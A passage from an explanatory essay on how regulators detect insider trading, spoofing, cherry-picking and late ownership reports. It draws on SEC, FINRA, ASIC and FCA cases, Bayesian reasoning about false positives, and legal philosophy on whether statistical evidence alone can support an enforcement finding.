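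The reasoning is that people with reliable inside information seldom lose money on it, so the losers reasonably represent ordinary trading. If the winners were just luckier, their trades should look much the same. But skilled investors may also trade differently from the losers. And an insider whose expected deal collapses will be among the losers, so the model will treat the trade as normal.

In back-tests, ATLAS could identify all or nearly all proven instances of past insider trading. This result is encouraging but incomplete because it does not include a false positive rate, and a tool that flagged every profitable trade would do equally well.

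ARTEMIS seems to have remained in use. *SEC's Motives for AI Adoption Could Strengthen Market Oversight*, a January 2026 Bloomberg Government article by three consultants at Cornerstone Research, listed it among the SEC's market surveillance programs. The consultants warned that high error rates could overwhelm investigators with false positives or give them a false sense of security.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

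The Consolidated Audit Trail addresses some of the problems with bluesheets. The SEC approved the plan for this database in 2016. Exchanges and brokers must report every order in US shares and options, along with every change, cancellation and trade. Before the system was complete, its volume was estimated at 58 billion records a day.

With these records, analysts can see who traded a stock even if they don't already suspect it. They can count a trader's failures as well as successes, and compare the trader with the whole market. They can also study orders that never led to a trade, which matters for detecting some kinds of manipulation.

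In February 2025 the SEC exempted brokers from reporting the names, addresses and birth years of most individual American customers to the Consolidated Audit Trail. Brokers supply a coded identifier instead, which lets analysts follow one customer across several firms without seeing who it is. To learn the name, staff have to ask a broker, and the account holder may not be the person placing the orders.

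The SEC has used the Trail in several recent cases. In August 2025 it sued Justin Chen and Jun Zhen, who had worked for a company that helps other companies submit their SEC filings. It accused them of trading on clients' unpublished news at least 13 times between about January and June 2025, making more than $2 million. According to the SEC (2025), the investigation began in the Market Abuse Unit, which used the Trail "to analyze" the pair's suspicious trading. That wording leaves open whether the Trail first flagged the trades or helped staff examine trades they had learned of another way.

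Prosecutors had already brought criminal charges in June, around when the alleged trading ended. A judge later sentenced Chen to 27 months in prison for conspiracy, as the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York announced in *Employee of Securities Filing Agent Sentenced to 27 Months in Prison*.

### Woojae Jung and his friend's account

The case of Woojae Jung, a vice president at Goldman Sachs, shows how much work can remain after a tool finds the right account. When the SEC sued him in May 2018, the head of its Market Abuse Unit said that "our data analysis uncovered the account's suspicious trading pattern" and that the unit then traced the trading to Jung (SEC, 2018). Bloomberg Law's *Goldman Banker Snared by AI as U.S. Government Embraces New Tech* (2019) described the tool as a proprietary algorithm. The SEC's announcement did not name the tool, so it may or may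 not have been ARTEMIS.

The account was in the name of Sungrok Hwang, a friend of Jung's who lived in South Korea. The SEC's *Complaint* (2018) alleged that between February 2015 and July 2017 it traded ahead of news about 12 companies and made more than $140,000. Five of the 12 give an idea of the pattern:

| Company | First purchase | News became public | Price rise | Approximate profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
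| Foresight Energy | March 13, 2015 | March 15, 2015 | 12% | $900 |
| KLA-Tencor | October 20, 2015 | October 21, 2015 | 19% | $64,000 |
| FEI | May 18, 2016 | May 27, 2016 | 14% | $8,000 |
| Nimble Storage | February 6, 2017 | March 7, 2017 | 47% | $4,500 |
| WebMD | June 29, 2017 | July 24, 2017 | 20% | $3,800 |

Someone searching one security at a time could easily have missed most of these trades. The Foresight purchase, for example, was only 400 shares. The KLA-Tencor purchase was more conspicuous: 100 out-of-the-money call contracts, bought the day before the announcement. KLA-Tencor and another company, SanDisk, accounted for nearly three-quarters of the profit. One highly profitable options bet could have been luck, but the smaller trades make the whole record hard to explain that way.

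The trading pattern pointed to Hwang, who had no obvious way of knowing about a dozen American deals. Goldman had advised on each deal or discussed it with one of the parties. According to the South China Morning Post, the trading continued until 2017, when the SEC asked Goldman for information about its employees.

Investigators then had to connect Jung, a Goldman employee, to the account in Hwang's name. The broker's server recorded the internet address used for each login, and three of these addresses belonged to internet subscriptions in Jung's name. Hwang's account had been accessed from those three addresses more than 600 times in total. At least ten other addresses had been used to access both that account and Jung's own account at Fidelity, sometimes only minutes or hours apart.

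The money in the account was also linked to Jung. An apparent relative who lived at his New York address put in $7,000, and a former colleague put in $19,000. In July 2016 someone tried to move $5,600 from the account to a friend of Jung's, and the broker rejected the transfer. A caller using a mobile number registered to Jung then claimed to be Hwang and asked why.

None of this proved that he had inside information when the account traded, so the SEC also used the bank's records. These showed, for example, that Jung worked on a plan to split the chemicals company W.R. Grace in two and opened the deal files on February 3 and 4, 2015. On the morning of February 4, someone logged in to Hwang's account from an address that had also been used for Jung's Fidelity account, and placed orders for call options later that day. The company announced the split on February 5.

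The evidence of access was more direct for some deals than for others. In its complaint, the SEC said that Jung had worked on three of the 12 and gave dates on which he opened the files. For the other nine, it mostly pointed to colleagues in his San Francisco office who knew about the deal or were working on it. If the SEC had charged him over one of those nine alone, a defence lawyer could much more easily have suggested that he never heard about it.

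Prosecutors brought a parallel case covering at least 10 companies and more than $130,000 in profits (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Investment Bank Vice President Arrested In Insider Trading Scheme*, 2018). Jung pleaded guilty to securities fraud, so no jury decided how much the trading pattern proved. A court sentenced him to three months in prison, fined him $30,000 and ordered him to forfeit $130,000, according to the SEC (2019). He also settled with the SEC and accepted a bar from the securities industry.

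### The allegations against Chetram Balli

The case against Chetram Balli is much newer and so far consists of allegations. Balli had worked since 1989 at the law firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore, where he prepared legal documents and SEC filings for its attorneys. On November 12, 2026, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn accused him of trading ahead of at least five of the firm's deals, including Paramount Skydance's $110 billion acquisition of Warner Bros. Discovery. They put his profits at more than $70,000 (Robert, 2026, *Former Cravath employee charged with insider trading*).

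The SEC sued him the same day. In its release, the SEC alleges at least eight trades between May 2025 and October 2026 and about $55,000 in profits, according to Basis Desk's *SEC Charges Law Firm Worker in $55,000 Insider Case* (2026), an AI-generated summary. The SEC and the prosecutors may have counted different trades or calculated the profits differently.

How the SEC found Balli is less clear than some coverage suggests. Basis Desk reported that the Market Abuse Unit "uncovered" the trades by analysing data from the Consolidated Audit Trail. Another automated summary, AiSeek's *SEC charges Chetram Balli with insider trading* (2026), also put the Trail at the start of the investigation, but noted that the available facts do not describe the records or methods the analysts used. In the Chen and Zhen case, the SEC claimed only that it had used the Trail to analyse suspicious trades. Balli's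 case therefore does not yet prove that software searching the whole market can find an insider unprompted.

Trading data could show that an account bought shares before several announcements. Public documents would then show which law firms had worked on the deals, and an analyst could look for a firm common to them. But to prove the case, the SEC would need to show that Balli controlled the trading and had learned about each deal before he bought. The firm's records of who opened which documents could be very important evidence, as the bank's records were with Jung.

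The alleged trading continued until the month before the charges. In Jung's case, about ten months passed between the last purchase and the lawsuit. Better data may have helped the SEC move faster, but the investigations could also have differed in other ways. Law360's *Ex-Cravath Staffer In Plea Talks After Insider Trading Charge* reports, citing a court filing, that Balli is considering a plea deal, so he may not contest the criminal charge.

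### Unusual options trading before takeovers

Cases like these reveal little about how much insider trading goes uncharged. To investigate that question, Patrick Augustin, Menachem Brenner and Marti Subrahmanyam looked for US takeovers in which trading in the target company's options was unusually heavy before the announcement.

The researchers found unusual options trading before many of the takeovers in their sample. The extra trading was concentrated in out-of-the-money call options that would soon expire, which someone who knew a bid was imminent would want to buy. They concluded that innocent explanations, including press rumours and deals that investors could have predicted, didn't account for all of it. The options trades in SEC insider trading cases looked similar, yet the SEC had brought cases over only a small share of the takeovers in the sample.

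The study measured the total volume of trading before each deal, and unusual volume can come from one insider, a hundred speculators or a mixture of both, so the difference can't be read as a count of insider traders who escaped. Even if someone traded illegally, the SEC may have been unable to identify the person or prove where the information came from. Some suspicious trades will also have led to investigations that closed without charges. The research is good evidence that informed trading before takeovers is more common than enforcement cases suggest, but much weaker evidence about any particular buyer.

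### Spoofing and market making

Analysts looking for insider trading mostly examine completed trades. Spoofing means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel, so the important evidence is in the orders that never traded. To examine those orders, analysts reconstruct the order book, which lists the current offers to buy and sell at each price, and replay how it changed from moment to moment.

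Suppose the best offer to buy a share is $20.00 and the best offer to sell is $20.03. A trader who wants to buy cheaply places an order for 500 shares at $20.01, then places orders to sell 20,000 shares at prices between $20.04 and $20.06. Other traders see what looks like heavy selling pressure and become more willing to sell, and one of them accepts $20.01. Within a second, the trader cancels the sell orders. The trader can then do the reverse to sell the 500 shares at a higher price.

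Detection software looks for this sequence: a small order on one side of the market, much larger orders on the other, a trade on the small side, and a quick cancellation of the large orders. It might measure how lopsided the orders were, how long the large ones lasted, and how often the trader repeated the sequence. One occurrence is very weak evidence, but a trader who did it 200 times in a day and almost never let a large order trade would be a much better lead.

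Lawful market makers can produce a similar pattern. A market maker continuously offers to buy and sell the same share, hoping to earn the small difference between the two prices. It may cancel most of its orders, because it has to update its prices whenever the market moves to avoid trading at a loss. It may also have large sell orders in the book when someone sells it 500 shares. If the price of a related share or fund moves at that moment, its software might cancel the sell orders within milliseconds and place new ones at different prices. A tool that measured only cancellation rates would constantly flag market makers.

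Orders placed after the small trade can help distinguish a market maker from a spoofer. A market maker that has just bought shares usually has more reason to sell than before, so we would expect it to replace the cancelled sell orders quickly. A spoofer no longer needs those orders once the purchase has gone through. Analysts can also check whether cancellations tend to follow price changes elsewhere in the market or only the trader's own purchases, and whether the large orders were ever close enough to the best price to have a realistic chance of trading. These comparisons can make spoofing much more or less plausible, but showing that the trader intended to cancel the orders when placing them usually takes more evidence.

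## How likely a flagged trader or firm is to have broken the law

Insider trading is so rare that even a very accurate tool will mostly flag innocent people. In a hypothetical market with 2,000,000 trading accounts, 200 were used for insider trading in the past year. A tool that flags 80 percent of those 200 accounts and 0.1 percent of the rest would flag 160 accounts used for insider trading and about 2,000 others. Only about 7 percent of the flagged accounts would have been used for insider trading.

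The tool correctly clears 99.9 percent of innocent accounts, but there are about 10,000 innocent accounts for every guilty one, so it wrongly flags about 10 accounts for each one that is guilty. Many people would overestimate the chance that a flagged account is guilty because the tool is so accurate on innocent accounts.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the same answer and makes it easier to add more evidence later. In its odds form, with $G$ for guilty, $I$ for innocent and $E$ for the evidence, it is:

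$$\frac{P(G \mid E)}{P(I \mid E)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(I)} \times \frac{P(E \mid G)}{P(E \mid I)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds of guilt before the evidence, here about 1 to 10,000. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the person is guilty than if innocent. For this flag it is 80 percent divided by 0.1 percent, or 800. Multiplying the two gives odds of 0.08 to 1, which is a probability of 0.08 divided by 1.08, or 7.4 percent.

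The flag is strong evidence, since it makes guilt about 740 times more probable. The adviser model described earlier had a likelihood ratio of only about 5, but a similar share of its flags were correct because fraud was about a hundred times more common in its data.

### Records that arise by luck

Some innocent accounts look suspicious by chance. Suppose an analyst uses software to search 2,000,000 accounts and finds one with a run of well-timed purchases that luck would produce only once in 100,000 accounts. About 20 innocent accounts in that search should have a record that good. The run would be much more striking if the analyst had picked the account in advance.

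Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons. It gets worse as analysts look for more patterns. If they look for ten unrelated patterns, each equally rare, they should expect about 200 matches by chance.

The "1 in 100,000" figure is the probability that an innocent account would have such a record, not the probability that the account holder is innocent. The second probability also depends on how many guilty accounts have records this good. If 40 of the 200 guilty accounts do, there are 60 such accounts in total and a third of them are innocent. If only 5 do, perhaps because most insiders trade on one or two tips and never build up a long record, 20 of the 25 accounts are innocent, even though the 1 in 100,000 figure hasn't changed. Confusing the two probabilities is known as the prosecutor's fallacy, after its use in criminal trials.

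The regulator could flag only much rarer records. To keep the chance of flagging even one lucky account down to 5 percent, it would need a threshold of about 1 in 40 million. A trader who makes 40 purchases, each with a 4 percent chance of being well timed, would then be flagged at 13 well-timed purchases instead of nine. Woojae Jung, the Goldman Sachs banker, allegedly traded ahead of news about 12 companies, so with 40 purchases he would not have been flagged.

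### Innocent explanations and how to test them

Calculations about luck also leave out people who had a lawful reason to trade when they did. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) flags accounts that traded profitably in the ten trading days before an important announcement, if the trading was also unusual for that account or for the market compared with the previous 60 trading days. According to ASIC's *Review of Australian equity market cleanliness* (2024), this method flagged an average of 0.56 percent of the accounts that traded before each announcement. About 53 percent of announcements had some flagged trading.

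The flagged share rose from 0.48 to 0.69 percent early in the pandemic. ASIC thought misconduct might have increased, but it also pointed to much heavier trading, more volatile prices and an influx of new investors. A new account's first purchase can look unusual simply because there is no trading history to compare it with. An investigator can check whether the holder previously traded through another broker, and whether the account later made similar purchases when no announcement was coming.

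Public rumours are another common cause. In late 2023 the flagged share rose again, when more deals were appearing in the press before the companies announced them. Somebody may have leaked those stories illegally, but a person who bought after reading one could be innocent. The investigator compares the time of the order with the times of articles and social media posts, because an order placed an hour before the first article needs another explanation. The investigator also checks whether many unconnected accounts bought at the same moment.

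A sector strategy, such as buying small drug companies that might attract a bid, also produces some well-timed purchases. To test this explanation, the investigator checks the trader's full record for purchases of similar companies that received no bid. If the trader bought only the eventual target, or put far more money into it than usual, the strategy is a weak explanation for the purchase.

A hedge is a trade that reduces the risk of another position. A fund that has bet against a company may buy call options on its shares to limit the loss if the price rises. If a takeover follows, the options look well timed, although the fund may have lost money overall. An investigator therefore needs the fund's positions at every broker, including derivatives that don't appear in stock exchange data.

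Some people copy trades from a newsletter, an app or a friend. The investigator can check whether the trader copied the source's bad trades as well as its good ones, and how soon after each recommendation the trader bought. If the copying is genuine, the investigator can then examine the source, who may have had inside information even if the followers didn't know that.

Data errors can also make lawful trades look as if they were made before the news came out. Suppose a company publishes news at 4:05 p.m. in London, which is usually 11:05 a.m. in New York, and a database records it as 4:05 p.m. New York time. Someone who reads the news and buys five minutes later will appear to have bought almost five hours early. Checking the original announcement and the broker's order record should expose the mistake.

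Many unusual trades can have the same innocent cause. In 2020 and early 2021, small investors coordinated on social media to buy "meme stocks" such as GameStop. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, looked for manipulation and for false claims about the companies. In FINRA's *Fraud Stoppers* (2022), Sam Draddy, who led its market investigations, said that for the most part his team hadn't found either.

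### Evidence that does not come from the trades

Ruling out innocent explanations can make an account look more suspicious, but new evidence can change the probability of guilt much more. Suppose investigators check whether each of the 2,160 flagged account holders has a close personal tie to someone who knew the news in advance. Suppose also that half of the guilty ones have such a tie, compared with 1 percent of the innocent ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 50. Multiplying the earlier odds of 0.08 by 50 gives odds of 4 to 1, or an 80 percent probability of guilt, for an account holder with such a tie. This group would contain 80 guilty and about 20 innocent people.

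The 1 percent must be the share with a close tie among innocent people who traded that stock and set off the tool, not among the general public. Employees' relatives may buy the company's shares simply because they have heard of it, which would make close ties more common among these traders. If 5 percent of them had a close tie, the likelihood ratio would be 10 and the probability of guilt only about 44 percent.

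Evidence from the same trades usually adds much less. A second tool might measure the size of each purchase. Across the whole market it flags 90 percent of guilty accounts and 1.8 percent of innocent ones, so its likelihood ratio is also 50. But the first tool flagged accounts partly because of large purchases, so the second flags 95 percent of the guilty accounts on the first tool's list and 90 percent of the innocent ones. That leaves 152 guilty accounts and 1,800 innocent ones, and the probability that a flagged account is guilty rises only from 7.4 to 7.8 percent. Investigators can multiply the two ratios only if the tools' errors are independent, meaning that an innocent account flagged by the first tool is no more likely than any other innocent account to be flagged by the second, and the same is true of guilty accounts.

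Evidence from outside the trading data can also lose much of its value if investigators keep searching until they find something. FINRA's *Insider Trading Detection* (2024) describes using social media and geographic proximity to find links between traders and insiders. Suppose an investigator checks for 30 unrelated kinds of link, such as a shared school, former employer or neighbourhood, and each applies to 2 percent of innocent people. About 45 percent of innocent people will have at least one, so finding some link would have a likelihood ratio of at most 2.2. A specific link, such as living with the company's finance chief, is much stronger evidence.

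FINRA checks for such ties by sending insiders the names of people whose trades looked suspicious and asking whom they recognise. One list went to Usama Malik, then finance chief of the drug company Immunomedics, and included his girlfriend, Lauren Wood. According to FINRA, Malik didn't identify her as his girlfriend and falsely said they had not been in contact during the relevant period, although they lived together. Investigators could establish where the two lived without relying on the trades.

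### How many alerts become cases

Real regulators can't count their false positives this neatly, but some have published how many alerts led to further work. ASIC took over surveillance of the main Australian stock exchange in August 2010. The table combines its figures for the first five months, the next six months (ASIC, 2011), the second half of 2011, and the second half of 2013 (ASIC, 2014). The last column can be calculated from the others.

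| Period | Alerts | Matters examined further | Referred for investigation | Alerts per referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August–December 2010 | 28,512 | 91 | 17 | 1,677 |
| January–June 2011 | 23,494 | 121 | 35 | 671 |
| July–December 2011 | 20,029 | 131 | 23 | 871 |
| July–December 2013 | 19,255 | 102 | 31 | 621 |

Staff made about one referral for every 860 alerts. Most of the reduction came when they decided which matters to look into, and they referred about one in four of those. Only 6 of the 23 referrals in the second half of 2011 concerned insider trading; the others concerned market manipulation, late disclosure and breaches of trading rules.

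These figures don't mean that 859 out of 860 alerts were false. Several alerts may concern the same trading, some real violations probably never got past the first look, and a referral is only the start of an investigation. The FCA, the UK regulator, warned against drawing conclusions from such counts in *Information on insider dealing* (2023), a response to a freedom of information request. It said that one case may come from a single alert or from dozens of alerts and reports, and that it doesn't aim for a fixed conversion rate.

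Firms must report suspicious orders and trades to the FCA, which received 3,124 such reports about insider dealing in 2025. On July 31 of that year, 37 of its 376 open enforcement cases concerned insider dealing, according to the law firm Ashurst. Clearly, most reports don't lead to a case of their own, but the ratio of cases to reports isn't a success rate, because some of the cases will have begun years earlier.

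Even the cases that people choose to pursue often end without action. Linklaters' *FCA releases latest stats on enforcement* reports that the FCA closed 36 enforcement operations of all kinds in 2025/26, 44 percent of them without further action. The FCA's *Enforcement data* reports that more than 40 percent of whistleblowing disclosures led to direct action. "Direct action" probably has a much lower threshold than a formal investigation. Still, whistleblowers often know things that trading data can't reveal, so a higher yield from their disclosures would not be surprising.

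Some flags lead to convictions. In September 2021, Cameron Waugh, a corporate adviser, bought shares in Genesis Minerals while advising on the company's plan to issue new shares. ASIC's method flagged his trading even though the share price had not moved before the announcement. Waugh pleaded guilty and received a two-year prison sentence, according to ASIC's *Equity market cleanliness snapshot report* (2024).

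### What better software would have to improve

A better model could raise the share of flags that are correct, mainly by flagging fewer innocent accounts. If the hypothetical tool caught all 200 guilty accounts instead of 160, the probability of guilt after a flag would rise only from 7 to 9 percent. To raise that probability to 50 percent while still catching 160, the tool could flag only 160 innocent accounts, so its false positive rate would have to fall from 0.1 percent to about 0.008 percent. If a stricter threshold meant it caught only 80 guilty accounts, the rate would have to fall to 0.004 percent.

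More data might make that possible, for instance by letting the software recognise hedges, but it also creates more opportunities for chance matches. In FINRA's *Key Statistics*, the average number of market events processed each day rose from 315.4 billion to 716 billion over five years, while annual market abuse referrals fell from 1,781 to 1,369. These figures suggest that the number of leads doesn't simply grow with the amount of data, but they don't test FINRA's software, because the referrals may have improved or the amount of misconduct may have changed.

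ASIC's attempt to remove false positives also had an unclear result. After it adjusted its alerts in 2011, the number of alerts fell by about 15 percent from one half-year to the next, while referrals fell by a third. There were so few referrals that their larger fall could easily be due to chance.

Nobody knows how many people trade on inside information, and the chance that a flagged account is guilty depends on that number. If the hypothetical market had 20 guilty accounts instead of 200, and the tool's error rates stayed the same, less than 1 percent of the accounts it flagged would be guilty. With 2,000 guilty accounts, about 44 percent would be.

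The number of flags is weak evidence of whether 20 or 200 accounts are guilty. With 20 guilty accounts there would be about 2,016 flags, and with 200 about 2,160. A rise in the false positive rate from 0.1 to 0.107 percent would add about as many flags, and ASIC's flagged share changed by far more than that during the pandemic.

This makes it hard to calibrate a model, or adjust its scores so that, for example, about 7 percent of the accounts with a score of 7 percent are guilty. Checking random accounts would give a fair sample, as random examinations do for advisers, but insider trading is too rare for this to work well. If 1 in 10,000 accounts is guilty, a regulator that thoroughly investigated 1,000 at random would have only about a 10 percent chance of finding a guilty one.

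### Cheap checks and costly investigations

A flag that is usually wrong can still be worth following up. The break-even probability for any step is roughly its cost divided by the value of finding a real violator. If finding one is worth $200,000 to the public, a $500 check of the account holder's ties is worthwhile at any probability above 0.25 percent, while a $100,000 investigation requires a probability of at least 50 percent. A flag with a 7 percent chance of being correct would therefore justify the check but not the investigation.

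Checking accounts for ties before investigating them saves a lot of money. Fully investigating all 2,160 accounts would cost $216 million, or $1.35 million for each guilty account, even if every investigation reached the right answer. Checking them all for ties would cost about $1.1 million, and investigating the 100 with a tie would cost another $10 million. Together, the two steps would cost about $139,000 for each of the 80 guilty accounts found. They would miss the other 80 guilty accounts, so an account without a tie would still have about a 4 percent probability of guilt, which is high enough to justify another cheap check.

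FINRA's investigations take about six to eight months, and in 2024 it had about 65 people working on insider trading and front running (trading ahead of customers' orders). It therefore narrows the millions of trades around an announcement to the most suspicious accounts before investigating the traders. The FCA says it is "comfortable with various levels of false positives" among its alerts, which makes sense if staff can dismiss most of them quickly.

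Sometimes a simple request for information leads to evidence that makes a violation far more likely than it appeared from the trades alone. After the oil company BP announced that it was buying TravelCenters of America, FINRA asked both companies for information. A BP manager who had worked on the deal mentioned the request to her husband, Tyler Loudon. Braine's *FINRA Plays a Vital Role in Exposing Insider Trading* reports that a week later he confessed to her that he had bought TravelCenters shares using what he had learned from her. She told her supervisor, and BP's lawyers told FINRA. Loudon later pleaded guilty and agreed to forfeit $1.7 million.

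How likely a violation must be to justify a step also depends on the harm that step could do to innocent people. A request for a broker's records may never affect the account holder, but an investigation can mean months of legal bills and trouble at work. An asset freeze or a public accusation can do far more damage, so the probability needed to justify either could be well above 50 percent.

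## Whether statistical evidence alone can support an enforcement finding

In 2017, the SEC economist Bauguess said that a machine learning prediction "cannot – and should not" be the only basis for an enforcement action, and that the SEC still needed corroboration, such as testimony or documents. He took this view even though a model that put the probability of fraud at 60 percent might seem to meet the civil standard of proof, which requires that a violation be more likely than not. He thought software might eventually write reports describing a possible violation and the reasons for suspecting it, but he expected staff to evaluate and corroborate those too.

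Bauguess did not spell out his reasoning, but one natural argument is that a finding concerns what a particular person or firm did. A prediction is based on how often similar people or firms did it, which doesn't settle whether this one did, so the regulator needs some evidence tied to this one. Someone who thinks proof is just a matter of probability will reject that conclusion, because if 60 percent of firms exactly like this one committed fraud, and we know nothing else, then this one probably did too.

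Statistical evidence raises a difficult question when it puts the probability of guilt above 50 percent. The adviser model described earlier falls well short of that, because about 19 out of 20 of its flags were wrong. But in the hypothetical market with 2,000,000 accounts, about 100 people had both a flagged account and a close tie to someone who knew the news, and 80 of them were guilty. If a probability above 50 percent is enough, the SEC could sue all 100 on that evidence, win every case, and be wrong about 20 of them.

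### The rodeo and the unidentified bus

In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can say who paid. The organisers sue one spectator for the price of admission, and the probability that he didn't pay is 50.1 percent. The same is true of every other spectator, so if that probability were enough to prove a case, the organisers could win 1,000 lawsuits and collect from the 499 people who had paid. Cohen thought this plainly unjust, and took it as a reason to doubt that legal proof is a matter of mathematical probability.

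The number of wrong verdicts can't explain the injustice. Ruling against all 1,000 spectators would produce 499 wrong verdicts, while ruling for all of them would produce 501. If 900 people had climbed the fence, ruling against everyone would produce only 100 wrong verdicts, while ruling for everyone would produce 900. Many people would still object to making a particular spectator pay when nobody has any evidence of what he did.

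A Massachusetts court faced a real version of the problem in *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945). At about one in the morning, Betty Smith swerved to avoid a bus and hit a parked car. She couldn't identify the bus. Rapid Transit ran the only licensed bus route on that street, so the bus was probably the company's, but a private or chartered bus could also have used the road. The court accepted that the mathematical chances might somewhat favour Smith's claim, but held that this was not enough for a jury to find the company liable.

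Perhaps Smith should have looked for better evidence. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, suggested in *Howard v. Wal-Mart Stores* (1998) that when a plaintiff offers only statistics, a court may suspect that the plaintiff didn't investigate properly or found something unhelpful. That suspicion would be especially reasonable for the SEC, which has subpoena power. But it can't explain why statistics seem insufficient in the rodeo example, where no better evidence exists.

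### What ties evidence to one person

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that the proportion of the rodeo crowd that paid lacks the right causal connection to what the spectator did. Evidence can have that connection because the act caused it, as when a witness testifies that she saw him climb the fence, or because it points to a cause of the act, such as a motive.

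In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher call evidence "sensitive" if it would probably not have led a court to the same conclusion had that conclusion been false. Eyewitness testimony usually meets this test. If a spectator accused of sneaking in had paid at the gate, the witness would probably not have reported seeing him on the fence.

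The headcount doesn't. Suppose 900 people climbed the fence, including this spectator. If he had paid instead, 899 would have climbed it, and the case against him would look the same. (Cohen's own numbers are an awkward special case, because one more paying spectator would bring the probability down to exactly 50 percent.)

Enoch and his colleagues thought sensitivity mattered to the law largely because of incentives. If courts ruled on the headcount alone, a spectator who knew that most of the crowd was climbing the fence would gain nothing by buying a ticket, since he would lose the lawsuit anyway. A regulator that penalised firms for their risk scores would create the same problem. A past violation raises a firm's score whether or not the firm is stealing from its clients this year, so a firm with a violation on its record could not avoid a penalty by acting honestly now.

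Frederick Schauer's *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) challenges the idea that any evidence is purely about one individual. We believe the witness at the fence because we generalise from other people, who are usually right when they have good eyesight, good light and no reason to lie.

The bus case shows the force of this objection. Suppose one company runs half the buses on a road, and a witness who identifies buses correctly 80 percent of the time says she saw one of that company's buses. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the bus was the company's is 80 percent. It would also be 80 percent with no witness if the company ran 80 percent of the buses. A court that accepts the testimony but rejects the market share therefore needs a better reason than that market share is a statistic.

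One difference between the witness's testimony and the company's market share is sensitivity to the facts. The court can use the witness's 80 percent accuracy rate to decide how far to trust her, but what she reports still depends on which bus she saw. The company's market share would have been the same whichever bus it was. Schauer is right that courts couldn't exclude every generalisation without excluding nearly all evidence, so containing probabilities is not enough reason to distrust evidence. It is more useful for a regulator to ask whether the evidence would look different if this person had obeyed the law.

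### Late ownership reports

A late ownership report is about as close as any securities violation comes to being provable by computer. Directors, senior officers and anyone who owns more than 10 percent of a public company generally have to report their trades in its shares on Form 4 within two business days. The form gives the date of the trade, and the SEC's filing system records when the form arrived. If an officer bought shares on Monday, March 2, 2026, and filed the form on Friday, March 20, software can calculate from those dates and a calendar that the form was 12 business days late.

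In September 2014 the SEC announced cases against 34 people and companies over late ownership reports, after staff used ranking algorithms to find those with especially high rates of late filing. It announced another sweep in September 2024. The ranking helped staff decide whom to charge, but the filing dates proved the violations. The SEC doesn't have to show that a late filer meant to break the rule. The dates are also sensitive evidence, meaning that they would have been different if the filer had been on time.

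Staff still have to check each match. The filer may have mistyped the date of the trade, or the trade may have qualified for an exemption or a later deadline. The filer may not have held a position that required a report at the time. These checks usually need only a few documents. An officer who left the paperwork to the company's lawyers is still responsible for it, although having delegated it might affect the penalty.

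Rule 105 of Regulation M also depends mostly on dates. It generally bars investors from buying shares in certain public offerings if they sold the same shares short (a bet that the price would fall) in the period just before the company set the offering price, usually five business days. The rule applies whatever the investor intended, so trading records can prove most of the case. Staff still have to check for exceptions, such as when trading decisions for two accounts at the same firm were made independently.

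### Cherry-picking and the World Tree case

Many investment advisers buy a large block of shares for several clients and then divide it among the clients' accounts. An adviser who waits until the end of the day to divide the shares can see which purchases have risen, keep those, and give clients the ones that have fallen, a practice called cherry-picking. Any single allocation could be innocent, so investigators have to look for a pattern.

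Suppose an adviser makes 100 block purchases, and by the close of trading 50 have risen and 50 have fallen. He puts 50 of the purchases in his own account and 50 in a client's. If he ignored the price changes, we would expect him to end up with about 25 of the winners. The probability that he would get at least 38 is:

$$P(X \geq 38) = \sum_{i=38}^{50} \frac{\binom{50}{i}\binom{50}{50-i}}{\binom{100}{50}}$$

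That probability is about 1 in 6 million, even though he left the client 12 winners. The calculation treats every way of dividing the purchases as equally likely. If he assigned each day's purchases as a block, and most shares rose or fell together on each day, a lopsided result would be much more likely, and an expert would have to allow for that.

*Securities and Exchange Commission v. World Tree Financial, L.L.C.* (Higginson, 2022) upheld a finding of cherry-picking that relied heavily on statistical analysis. Stephen Higginson is a judge on the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Louisiana, where World Tree was based. Wesley Perkins and Priscilla Gilmore owned the firm, which managed about $54 million, and Perkins allocated its trades. The broker Charles Schwab noticed suspicious allocations in mid-2015 and began asking questions. The SEC opened an investigation in November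 2016 and sued in September 2018.

Perkins sent Schwab most of his trades during the day, but 90 percent of the time he waited until the markets had closed to allocate them. Cathy Niden, an expert employed by the SEC, compared the first-day returns of three groups of accounts: those of Perkins and Gilmore, those of most of the firm's clients, and those of one client, Matthew LeBlanc, and his business. She found that from July 2012 to July 2015, Perkins had steered trades with good first-day returns to the first two groups and trades with bad ones to LeBlanc. She also analyzed some subsets of the trades separately, including day trades and trades made after LeBlanc complained about his accounts' poor performance.

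Niden testified that the chance of such patterns was less than one in a million if Perkins had allocated trades without regard to first-day returns. That is not the probability that he was innocent. It makes luck a very poor explanation, but an adviser could have a lawful strategy that produces the same pattern, such as giving short-term trades only to clients who wanted them.

The defence offered such explanations. Its expert, Charles Theriot, argued that Niden had wrongly assumed that all clients should receive identical returns, and had counted paper gains and losses on shares the accounts hadn't yet sold. Perkins said that only LeBlanc's accounts suffered certain losses because they had more money and therefore made many more trades. But more trades should have brought LeBlanc more winners as well as more losers. The trial judge accepted that Theriot could explain some of the imbalance,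 but not the overall pattern, and did not believe Perkins.

The judge also had evidence that didn't come from Niden. Schwab's investigator asked for records showing how World Tree allocated its trades, and Gilmore sent documents full of numbers that the investigator couldn't make sense of. The investigator then learned that the firm deleted its allocation information every day. World Tree's compliance manual required the firm to keep those records. It also required the firm either to decide each account's share before placing an order or to divide the trade in proportion to account size. LeBlanc testified that he had not wanted losses, for tax purposes or any other reason, and had never told Perkins to give him a disproportionate share of them. His testimony ruled out one of the few reasons a client might have accepted such allocations.

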